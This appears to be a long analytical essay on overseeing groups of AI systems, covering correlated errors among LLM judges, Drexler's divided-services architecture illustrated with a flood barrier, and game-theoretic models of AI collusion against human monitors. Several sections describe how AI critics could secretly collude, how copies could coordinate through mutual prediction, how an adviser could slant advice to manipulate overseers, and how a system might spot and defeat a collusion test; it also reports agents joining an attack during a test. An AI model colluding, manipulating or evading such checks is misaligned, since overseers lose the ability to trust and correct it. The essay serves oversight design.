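Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for difficulty. Nine models from seven companies judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

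n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. That number can't exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, and that difficult items explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

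Newer models still have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better in 400 cases where the better answer was known. A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
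|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from rival companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so choosing models from different companies added almost no independence. A leading model paired with a small open one had a correlation of 0.07.

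The closest thing to copies in these experiments was a pair of judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same small model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges given different styles of instruction were no more independent than judges given the same style, which suggests that rewording copies' prompts may not make them independent.

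The small models added independent evidence, but they were wrong so often that a vote of all eleven models was less accurate than a vote of the best three. They would be more useful where a single alarm can stop an action, though they would also raise more false alarms.

Developers can look for combinations of checkers that are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers with a file-compression program. If two models' answers compress well together, they share many patterns. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing the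 most different checkers instead of the most similar would roughly halve the excess agreement but not remove it.

Like spot checks, these comparisons work only on questions whose answers people know. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, which is a reason to expect the problem to grow.

### A group more capable than its members

A large group may also be more capable than any of its members. Bostrom called the extreme case a collective superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more modest "patchwork hypothesis", that AI with the full range of human skills may first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent plans the report, another finds the company filings, another extracts the figures and another writes code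 to analyse them.

AI groups would probably coordinate better than human ones. Agents can exchange information very quickly, copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting aims, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that the idea of a single godlike mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy the accounts helped to run. They expect agents to split a hard problem among new copies of themselves, which may split it again, and then combine the results. The argument rests mostly on historical analogy, so it gives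 reason to take groups seriously but not to rule out a single dominant system.

The case that many copies can do more than one is strongest for tasks whose answers can be checked. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof, and the attempts are independent, 1,000 copies will almost certainly find one, and a proof checker can pick it out. Without a checker, extra attempts help much less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote.

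### Testing one model at a time

If a group of copies can do things a single copy cannot, testing one copy is not enough. A copy that cannot carry out a long cyberattack alone might pass a safety test, even though 500 copies dividing the work could succeed. The capability gap between overseers and the group could then widen without anyone training a new model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be no clear moment when such a group becomes generally capable. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups complete and watching for tight clusters of agents that keep working together.

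Good behaviour by each copy doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose an AI purchasing agent at a hospital hears of a possible drug shortage and sensibly orders a few extra boxes. If 10,000 copies do the same at 10,000 hospitals on the same morning, they cause the shortage. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it.

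Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and stable risks. Rules written for individual models or systems will therefore probably miss dangers that arise when agents act in the world. Responsibility for those agents is also often divided among several companies.

Evans and colleagues doubt that developers can correct billions of agents one by one, as a parent corrects a child. They propose institutions with fixed roles, like a court, which can work with any competent judge, lawyers and jury. But a court also needs those people to be independent of one another. If copies of one model filled every role, the judge would tend to miss the same flaws in an argument as the lawyers.

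### What coordination costs

The main counter-argument is that large groups waste much of their effort. If each of 30,000 agents had to consult every other agent, they would need about 450 million channels. A single coordinator would need only 30,000 channels, but it would have to read 30,000 reports and would face the same shortage of attention as the human reviewers.

Some work also has to happen in order. If 5% of a project can't be split up, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A hundred copies would be about 17 times as fast, and 30,000 would be just under 20 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Other delays come from waiting for events in the real world. No AI can quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, an example from Anthropic reported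 in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Small experiments have also found little benefit from combining models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and no debate between models beat its strongest member. These were small groups of small models judging answers, so the results are weak evidence about thousands of superhuman copies dividing up a research programme. Coordination overhead probably makes a group much less capable than its size suggests, but a group with a hundredfold advantage in labour could lose most of that advantage and still be far ahead of its overseers.

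Tomašev and colleagues also treat these costs as controllable. If deploying and connecting agents is expensive, the network stays sparse and collective ability arrives later. Overseers could deliberately slow the network's growth by charging a small fee for each message between agents, sending requests between groups through a monitored gateway, or halting activity when agents begin creating new agents unusually fast. The researchers argue that a network of separate agents may be easier to govern than one opaque mind, because people can record what passes between the agents. As with containment, each restriction also makes the group less useful, so an owner competing with less cautious rivals has a reason to remove it.

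## Dividing work among systems that check one another

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get superintelligent work done without building a superintelligent agent. He treats intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, which developers can package as one mind with lasting goals or as many separate services. To translate a page, a service might draw on more chemistry, history and psychology than any person knows, but its task would end when the translation was finished.

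A collection of services could eventually do everything people can do, because some of the services would develop new ones. No single system would need to have all of those abilities.

Bostrom argues that high intelligence can go with almost any aim. Drexler finds this somewhat reassuring because the aim can be small, such as designing a pump within a week on a fixed budget. A system with that aim has little reason to collect resources or resist a shutdown. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those that failed to survive left no descendants, whereas developers select AI systems for doing tasks well. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which brings his essays together, he accepts that a system with persistent, unlimited goals would tend to seek power, but he regards such goals as a design choice that people can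 avoid.

### A flood barrier, step by step

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes Drexler's "agency architecture" for large projects. Competing AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out, and other systems monitor the work. The table applies this to a port city that wants protection from storm surges. It adds an opening step from Drexler's 2019 account of engineering design, in which AI systems turn a conversation into a specification.

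| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the brief | Talks with residents, engineers and the port | A written specification that the council signs | Solving the wrong problem |
| Propose | The specification, tide records, seabed surveys and a budget | Several complete plans with costs and risks | Missing a good option, or depending on one system's plan |
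| Criticise | The plans | A list of flaws, each with a calculation or simulation | Mistakes and hidden dangers |
| Choose | The surviving plans and comments from rival advisers | The council's decision and its conditions | A plan that meets the specification but harms something people value |
| Build | One task for each system, with a budget, a deadline and limited access | A finished part and its test results | A system gaining money or control that its task doesn't require |
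| Monitor | Sensor readings, accounts and site inspections | Reports to the council and proposed changes | Bad work, false reports and changed conditions |

In the brief, "protect the city" might become "keep the water below 3 metres at the old bridge in any storm up to the worst expected in 1,000 years, and let large ships through on at least 350 days a year". Councillors can read that sentence and object to it, much as a mathematician can read a formal theorem without following its proof.

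The design systems then generate many candidates, simulate them in storms and discard most of them. The critics look for problems the simulations left out, such as silt that would jam a plan's underwater hinge within ten years. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler suggests that people should usually reject poorly explained plans, so a system would gain little by making its design hard to follow. Like debate, this arrangement is limited by obfuscated arguments and shared blind spots.

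During construction, the system that buys steel might have £40 million to spend by March and no permission to hire anyone or write software. Another system writes the software that controls the gates, along with a proof that they close whenever the sensors report a dangerous water level. Drexler distinguishes quick tactical decisions, which people can leave to machines, from slow strategic ones. The council could not meet in time to close the gates during a storm, so it approves the closing rule in advance and a machine applies it in seconds.

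The monitors need sensors that the builders can't alter. If the monitors report that the ground under one pier is sinking four times as fast as predicted, the council can stop work there and ask for new proposals. Drexler argues that any sensible plan includes a way to revise it, so correction is part of the work. He therefore thinks an agency avoids the problem of a system that resists changes to its aims. This holds only if the systems doing the work have no stake of their own in the old plan.

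### Choosing without being steered

The proposing systems don't need a complete theory of what the city values. They can drop any plan that is worse than another in every respect and leave the remaining trade-offs to people. Suppose the critics leave four plans:

| Plan | Cost | Chance of a serious flood each year | Chance over 50 years | Effect on the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher river walls | £0.9 billion | 1 in 200 | 22% | None |
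| Movable gates | £1.8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Short closures |
| Fixed dam | £1.3 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5% | Closes for good |
| A second gate design | £2.1 billion | 1 in 500 | 10% | Long closures |

The second gate design costs more than the first, protects the city less and disrupts shipping more, so the systems can discard it. The council should choose among the other three, because that choice means weighing money, safety and jobs at the port.

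An adviser might still push the council towards one plan. Suppose the movable gates would prevent £4 billion of damage, and the council has a 50% chance of approving them after an honest description but a 90% chance after a slanted one. If developers reward the adviser for damage prevented, it can expect to prevent £2 billion of damage by being honest and £3.6 billion by slanting its advice. Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for the quality of the result *given that the council follows the advice*. The adviser is then credited with £4 billion whether the chance of approval is 50% or 90%, so it gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

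Like the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, this adviser has no incentive to influence its readers. But someone still has to estimate, long before the storms arrive, how much damage a barrier would prevent. Drexler also warns that competition among advisers could undo the remedy, because clients may prefer whichever adviser tells the most appealing story.

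### How far human organisations are a guide

Drexler's main evidence that such an arrangement can work is that people already use it. In the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, some teams drew up plans, others chose among them, and others did the work or checked it. Nobody involved understood the whole project or could have done it alone. Drexler thinks AI systems could fill these roles more reliably than people, because they need not have careers to advance and developers can keep a tested version unchanged.

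The comparison is weaker on supervision. A manager at a space agency can ask an engineer to explain a design until she understands it, but she may be unable to follow any explanation of a design produced by a superintelligence. Human staff also come from different schools, have friends outside work and fear prison, so it is hard to corrupt all the designers and inspectors at once. An agency whose roles are all filled by copies of one model lacks that variety.

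Human organisations can also ignore their own critics. In 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. A flood barrier could fail in the same way if the council ignored engineers' warnings because it had already promised voters an opening date.

### Would one integrated agent do better?

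Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, set out the main objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide among separate systems. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing about Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind, and he revised that impression as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that a capable AI might have parts, but he expected a system to work better if developers let it learn its own parts than if its parts had roles and connections that people can understand. If many services need the same skills, it may also be cheaper to train one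 system that has them all.

In a *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander expected market pressure to build agents that carry out plans if services that only suggest plans are less effective, and he couldn't see why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. For example, developers might train a system in a simulated world, as AlphaGo learned from simulated games, and this could give it drives like those of animals.

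Part of Drexler's 2019 account now looks dated. He expected efficiency to strip systems of abilities their task didn't need. Alexander, explaining the idea, saw no reason to build a single AI that both translates and plays Go. By 2026 the leading developers were selling general models that translate, write programs and prove theorems. Drexler had already adapted his account by then. His essay on open agencies describes roles, any of which a large and very capable model could fill, and in 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that being a generalist is one more specialised role.

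This change makes the arrangement workable but removes one of its protections. A specialised steel-buying system can't write malicious software, but a general model doing the same job might be able to, so developers have to rely on restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

Drexler's reply on efficiency is that a single agent would still have to propose designs, test them and track the budget, and that putting these jobs inside one opaque system only hides them. He thinks merging them would lose more than it gains. He also expects little loss from leaving choices to humans, because strategy depends more on quality than on speed.

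He is probably right about the flood barrier. Suppose the AI systems take two days to design it, the council takes two weeks to choose a design, and construction takes six years. Leaving out the council would shorten the project by less than 1%. But if AI systems can build a piece of software in two days, adding the same two weeks makes the project take eight times as long. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers, such as AI research and cyberattacks.

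### What divided systems achieved in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since built many systems that divide work among AI agents, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own test of research tasks. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, and the helpers could look up different companies at the same time.

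The divided system also used far more computing. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for single agents. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance. So part of the gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic also thought most coding tasks offered fewer chances to work in parallel.

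*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, gives a fairer comparison, because it held tools, instructions and computing budgets constant across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Compared with a single agent:

- On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better.
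- On web browsing, a team whose members talked directly to one another did about 9% better.
- On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

Errors grew to 17.2 times the single agent's level in teams whose members worked separately and never compared results, but to only 4.4 times that level when a coordinator reviewed the work. In the same study, adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that the advantage of dividing work shrinks as individual models improve, which supports Ngo.

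*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on a single coding project. At first all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, and 20 of them got through only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for the others. The project went better once Cursor assigned some agents to plan, others to write code, and another to judge whether to continue.

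This supports Drexler's claim that large tasks call for separate roles. But Cursor removed an "integrator", whose job was to control quality and settle conflicts, because it caused more delays than it prevented. A company under commercial pressure may well remove a checker for that reason, even if the checker would have caught sabotage.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000. While there were many separate tests to pass, each copy could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, and all the copies hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the files with an existing compiler, so that each copy had different bugs to find.

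Designing a flood barrier includes work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. Systems can simulate 10,000 storms at once, but the foundations depend on the weight of the gates, and the gates depend on the width of the channel. In all these projects, the agents were also trying to do what their developers asked. The results therefore measure the overhead of dividing work and how well division catches honest mistakes, but not how well it would contain a hostile superintelligence.

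### When the parts behave as one agent

Drexler sees an extraordinarily weak case for assuming, as some safety researchers did, that any group of capable AI agents would in effect be a single agent with one set of aims. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one, and agents that compete or criticise one another can produce results that no single planner would choose. The council can also question one adviser and then its rival, which it couldn't do with a single mind. He adds that a model that doesn't change between tasks can't bargain or adapt to another system's purposes, and that designers can make collusion harder by varying the systems' training and restricting their communication.

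The argument shows that a group *need not* act as one agent. Ngo's doubts are about the system that assigns the work. To combine services for any new task, a coordinator would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and the ability to follow long, complicated plans. For the flood barrier, that could mean six years of deciding which systems get work, what they know and how much they may spend. If the coordinator had aims of its own, it would have the specialised services as tools for pursuing them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that designers could split the coordinator too, and thought the real disagreement was about how much this would reduce performance.

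The city could appoint a new coordinator for each stage and require written handovers. The council could choose the monitors, because a coordinator that picks its own can avoid inspection. But each handover loses some of what the last coordinator learned, and the experiments on step-by-step planning suggest that these losses can be large.

Long tasks may also bring back the lasting goals that Drexler wants to avoid. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that systems skilled at long tasks tend to behave as if they want things. On this view, chatbots may have seemed to want little because they were poor at long projects. Drexler would answer that the coordinator's goal is still limited, because the barrier has a budget and a completion date. That is a reasonable answer about the goal people *assign*, but training may not give the coordinator exactly that goal.

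Including people in the arrangement doesn't guarantee good aims either. *AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply to one of Drexler's essays, describes any combination of people, technology and working rules as a system that can have preferences of its own. A company, for example, can keep polluting a river even if none of its employees wants the fish to die. Drexler lists harmful, agent-like behaviour arising from interactions among services as a risk that needs more study.

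### Approving what nobody can follow

Human choice protects people only if it can change the outcome. Ngo imagined a chief executive who takes strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can't improve on either system's work, her company has no reason to keep her, and it may merge the two systems and give the result an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

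Drexler nevertheless expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so in his view leaders gain little by giving up the final choice. When time is short, they can pick quickly from a good list. He would also use AI to predict which consequences people would object to, so that limited human attention goes to those.

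A leader can keep the right to decide without having much control. Suppose the critics miss serious flaws in 5% of plans, and the councillors, reading carefully, catch one in five of those flaws. Then 4% of plans go ahead with a serious flaw, compared with 5% if the councillors sign everything unread. Protection against engineering faults therefore depends almost entirely on the critics. The councillors contribute much more when they decide whether the city should close its port, because that depends on what residents want.

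Drexler's arrangement works best where people can divide a decision into technical claims that rival systems can test and value judgements that people can make for themselves. Some decisions mix the two. Whether to move a district inland depends on sea-level forecasts, the politics of the next 50 years and how much people would miss their homes. An adviser can frame all three together in a way that councillors cannot check.

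### A stronger system built elsewhere

A careful city, company or country might divide work among its AI systems while someone else builds a single agent with unlimited goals. Drexler thinks people will probably build such agents unless others prevent it, and notes that AI services would make them easier to build. Ngo expected such agents to eventually overtake any collection of services, because they would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving themselves. He didn't want to rely on every country agreeing to hold back.

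Drexler replies that the order of events matters. He expects superintelligent services to arrive before superintelligent agents, or at least thinks people could arrange this, and he wants people to use the services to build defences before the agents arrive. One group of systems would search for possible attacks and another for ways to block them, in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. People would then deploy the defences that survived with a wide safety margin, and keep watching for anyone gathering the physical means to cause great harm.

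In this picture, an agent's advantage depends on what everyone else has. Bostrom called an ability a "superpower" if it far exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. A superhuman hacker has such a power where software is poorly secured, but much less of one if defenders have already used equally capable systems to find its vulnerabilities. Drexler gives the example of the seL4 operating system, which has mathematical proofs of its security.

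The world would need defences even if one company solved alignment completely, because a well-behaved AI in one laboratory doesn't stop another laboratory from building a dangerous one. This is Drexler's strongest point against plans that focus only on one system's motives. But his own plan also depends on cooperation, since defenders need wide surveillance and permission to act on what they find. He acknowledges that the plan raises political questions he doesn't answer.

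The search for defences is dangerous. Drexler wants AI systems to look inside sealed simulators for military strategies that would bring destruction and power, so that rival systems can find counters to them. Until those counters are in place, the results would be a list of working attacks, and the people the defences were meant to stop could get it through a single theft.

Time may be the biggest difficulty. Suppose a country needs three years to replace the control software in its power stations, and the first dangerous agent appears 18 months after the services that make the work possible. Half the stations would still be running the old software. Drexler recommends drawing up plans before leaders ask for them, which would save some time, but engineers would still have to install the new software at every station.

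## When AI systems would collude

Drexler's agency architecture works only if its critics and monitors report problems honestly. If they secretly cooperate against the council choosing a flood barrier, the council will be misled by several systems that only appear to agree independently. Researchers disagree about whether people could prevent such collusion among systems far more intelligent than humans.

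### Three positions

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and argues that ordinary good design already favours the conditions that make it harder. Drexler recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish his answer to the problem of collusion.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design that hinders it |
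|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Effect of a defector | The plot works without everyone | One defector ruins the plot | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Critics earn rewards for finding proposers' mistakes |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | A few narrow channels | Each system receives only what its task needs |
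| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | An unchanging model answers each question separately |
| Shared knowledge | All know the situation, and know that the others do | Systems don't know the situation | Training leaves out facts about the wider arrangement |

Drexler claims only that designers can build some groups in which collusion fails, so an example of a group that would collude doesn't refute him. He thinks dismissing the whole approach would require showing that collusion is unavoidable in every arrangement, and he knows of no explicit argument for that.

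Yudkowsky imagines 20 AI systems much more intelligent than humans. If all 20 would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is arrogant to expect that people could trick them into betrayal. Each system could simply estimate how the others think and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky adds, they could bargain with a single system and wouldn't need 20. He accepts that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a traitor, but doubts that present training methods could deliberately produce such a group.

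A contributor to the same discussion took a position between them. They argued that two systems facing each other without restrictions, as in a debate, would almost certainly collude once they were intelligent enough, but a large and carefully designed group might not. Designers could also choose jobs in which collusion achieves very little. Suppose a program is looking for the shortest delivery route through 50 towns. It divides the routes into groups, calculates a length that no route in a group can beat, and discards the group if it has already found a shorter route. AI systems could suggest which groups to examine first. Bad suggestions would slow the search but couldn't make the answer wrong, because the program uses only its own calculations to discard groups.

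### Repeated dealings

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals cooperate without any agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, models when this happens. Suppose n companies sell the same product at the same cost and set their prices once per period. If they all charge a high price, they share a profit of 1, so each earns 1/n per period. A company that charges slightly less takes the whole profit of 1 for one period, but then the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again.

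Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period's profit, like γ in Saklakov's formula. Keeping the price high is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)),

and undercutting is worth 1. Collusion therefore lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. For AI systems that check one another, charging the high price corresponds to staying quiet about another system's bad work, and undercutting corresponds to reporting it for a reward.

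| Number of companies | Lowest weight on the next period that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

In a larger group, each member has less to lose when collusion ends and more to gain by cheating first. This supports Drexler's condition about numbers, but the protection depends on how long a period lasts. Suppose a system values profit a year from now half as much as profit today. If it sets prices once a year, δ is 0.5 and only two sellers can collude. If it sets them daily, δ is about 0.998 and up to 527 can. AI systems might respond to one another within seconds, and a system capable of long plans is probably patient. Large numbers may therefore give little protection where systems interact often.

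Hiding the systems' actions from one another helps more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to the model a chance ρ that a seller notices when its rival cheats. With two sellers and the payoffs above, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ρ). If each seller notices cheating only 10% of the time, δ must be at least 0.91, the same as for 11 sellers who see everything.

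Designers might also try to prevent collusion by including a few impatient systems. According to *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, this may not be enough, because patient companies can keep impatient ones colluding by giving them a larger share of the market. In that model, collusion depends on whether the average weight that the n sellers place on the future exceeds 1 − 1/n. Three sellers with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.67, so they can still collude.

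A system that makes one decision and keeps no memory of it has no future rewards to protect, so in this model it would always cheat rather than collude. Drexler recommends single decisions for this reason.

### The chance that someone talks

A plot against human overseers may be more fragile than a price cartel, because one member can end it by telling the overseers. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. The table compares three cases. In the first, the systems decide independently. In the second, similar training has given them a shared disposition. There is a 10% chance that all of them are willing to talk, in which case each has a 50% chance of doing so, and a 90% chance that none of them ever would. In the third, they are identical copies that always make the same choice.

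| Number of systems | Independent | Shared disposition | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 5% |

A system that would lose as much from discovery as it would gain from success should refuse to join a plot with a 64% chance of exposure, but should join one with a 10% chance. Drexler's argument therefore needs many systems that decide independently. Yudkowsky's objection applies to that assumption, because 20 systems that all work out the same best policy are really making one decision. Experiments have found that models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured whether they would also make the same choice about joining a plot.

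Exposing a plot helps only if people act on it. A system could accuse others falsely, and if people can't check the accusation, they face the same difficulty as a judge in a debate with obfuscated arguments. Some plots can also go ahead without every system taking part. According to METR, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

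People could make confessing more attractive. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes the same for AI systems, with larger benefits for earlier confessions. Suppose each member of a plot gets 10 if nobody confesses, 4 if it confesses, and nothing if it stays silent while another member confesses. In a group of 20, a member that thinks each of the others is 95% likely to stay silent sees only a 38% chance that all 19 will. Staying silent is then worth 3.8 on average, so it confesses. With only one partner, staying silent is worth 9.5, so it stays silent.

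The offer works by making members doubt one another, so it does little against copies that can be sure of one another's choices. It also fails if the systems don't believe that people will keep their promise.

### Cooperating without a second round

Both models leave out the possibility that systems could read or reliably predict one another. This can make cooperation worthwhile even if they meet only once. Consider two programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the situation that Salib and Goldstein see between people and AI systems:

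| | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
|---|---|---|
| First program cooperates | 2 each | First gets 0, second gets 3 |
| First program defects | First gets 3, second gets 0 | 1 each |

If neither program can see the other's code, both defect and get 1 each.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens when programs can read each other's code before they act. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates his idea with IsMeBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit IsMeBot, they get 2 each. If one player switches to a different program, IsMeBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs like this, where neither player can gain by switching, a program equilibrium.

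IsMeBot is brittle, because it will defect against a version of itself that differs by a single comment in the code. Barasz and co-authors described a sturdier approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop. One of their programs searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

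1. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of X existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true.
3. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove "a proof of X would make X true", one can prove X itself.
4. A proof of X therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that different proof-based programs cooperate with one another, so they don't need matching code.

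This removes the threshold in the pricing model. Suppose 20 sellers each submit a program that charges the high price if the other 19 programs are identical to it, and otherwise charges cost. If one seller instead submits a program that undercuts the others, their programs charge cost and that seller earns nothing. Prices stay high even in a single round, with any number of sellers, and even if none of them cares about the future. Limiting AI systems to single decisions without memory therefore protects people only if the systems can't predict one another.

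Program equilibrium supports Yudkowsky's claim that cooperation could be available to such systems, but it doesn't show that they would choose it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when programs can read one another. For example, two programs that always defect, whatever they read, are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone. Each system would still need a reason to expect the cooperative outcome.

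Current AI systems also can't read one another in this way, because proving what a large neural network will do is hard for AIs as well as for people. A superintelligence might still predict another system well without a proof. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines a weaker condition, in which a program cooperates with opponents that are similar enough to it.

Copies meet this condition automatically. Two copies in the same position will both cooperate or both defect, so each might reason that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2 and defecting to a payoff of 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Developers don't know whether a trained superintelligence would reason this way, or how to train it to do so or not.

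Drexler responds by treating copies as a single source of information. He also suggests saving a system's state and running it again under different conditions. For example, an overseer could send the saved system an invitation to collude. If it would accept 10% of the time, 50 reruns would have more than a 99% chance of producing at least one acceptance. A superhuman system might recognise the test, though, and refuse every time. Questioning systems separately and unpredictably gives people some protection even if the systems have agreed on everything in advance, as with the two isolated provers.

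### Could they be true opponents?

Collusion needs an outcome that both sides prefer. If a debate gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and the debaters care only about their scores, no outcome is better for both. But if each also values escaping human control at 5, and misleading the judge together lets them escape, both gain by doing so, whichever wins.

Some people expect power-seeking systems to be natural enemies, because only one can control everything. Suppose systems A and B could cooperate to remove people from power and then toss a coin for control. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a system in two cases. Rivals care only about winning control, while exact opposites dislike each other's victory as much as they value their own.

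| Outcome | Rivals (A, B) | Exact opposites (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A takes control | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B takes control | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| They remove people, then toss a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

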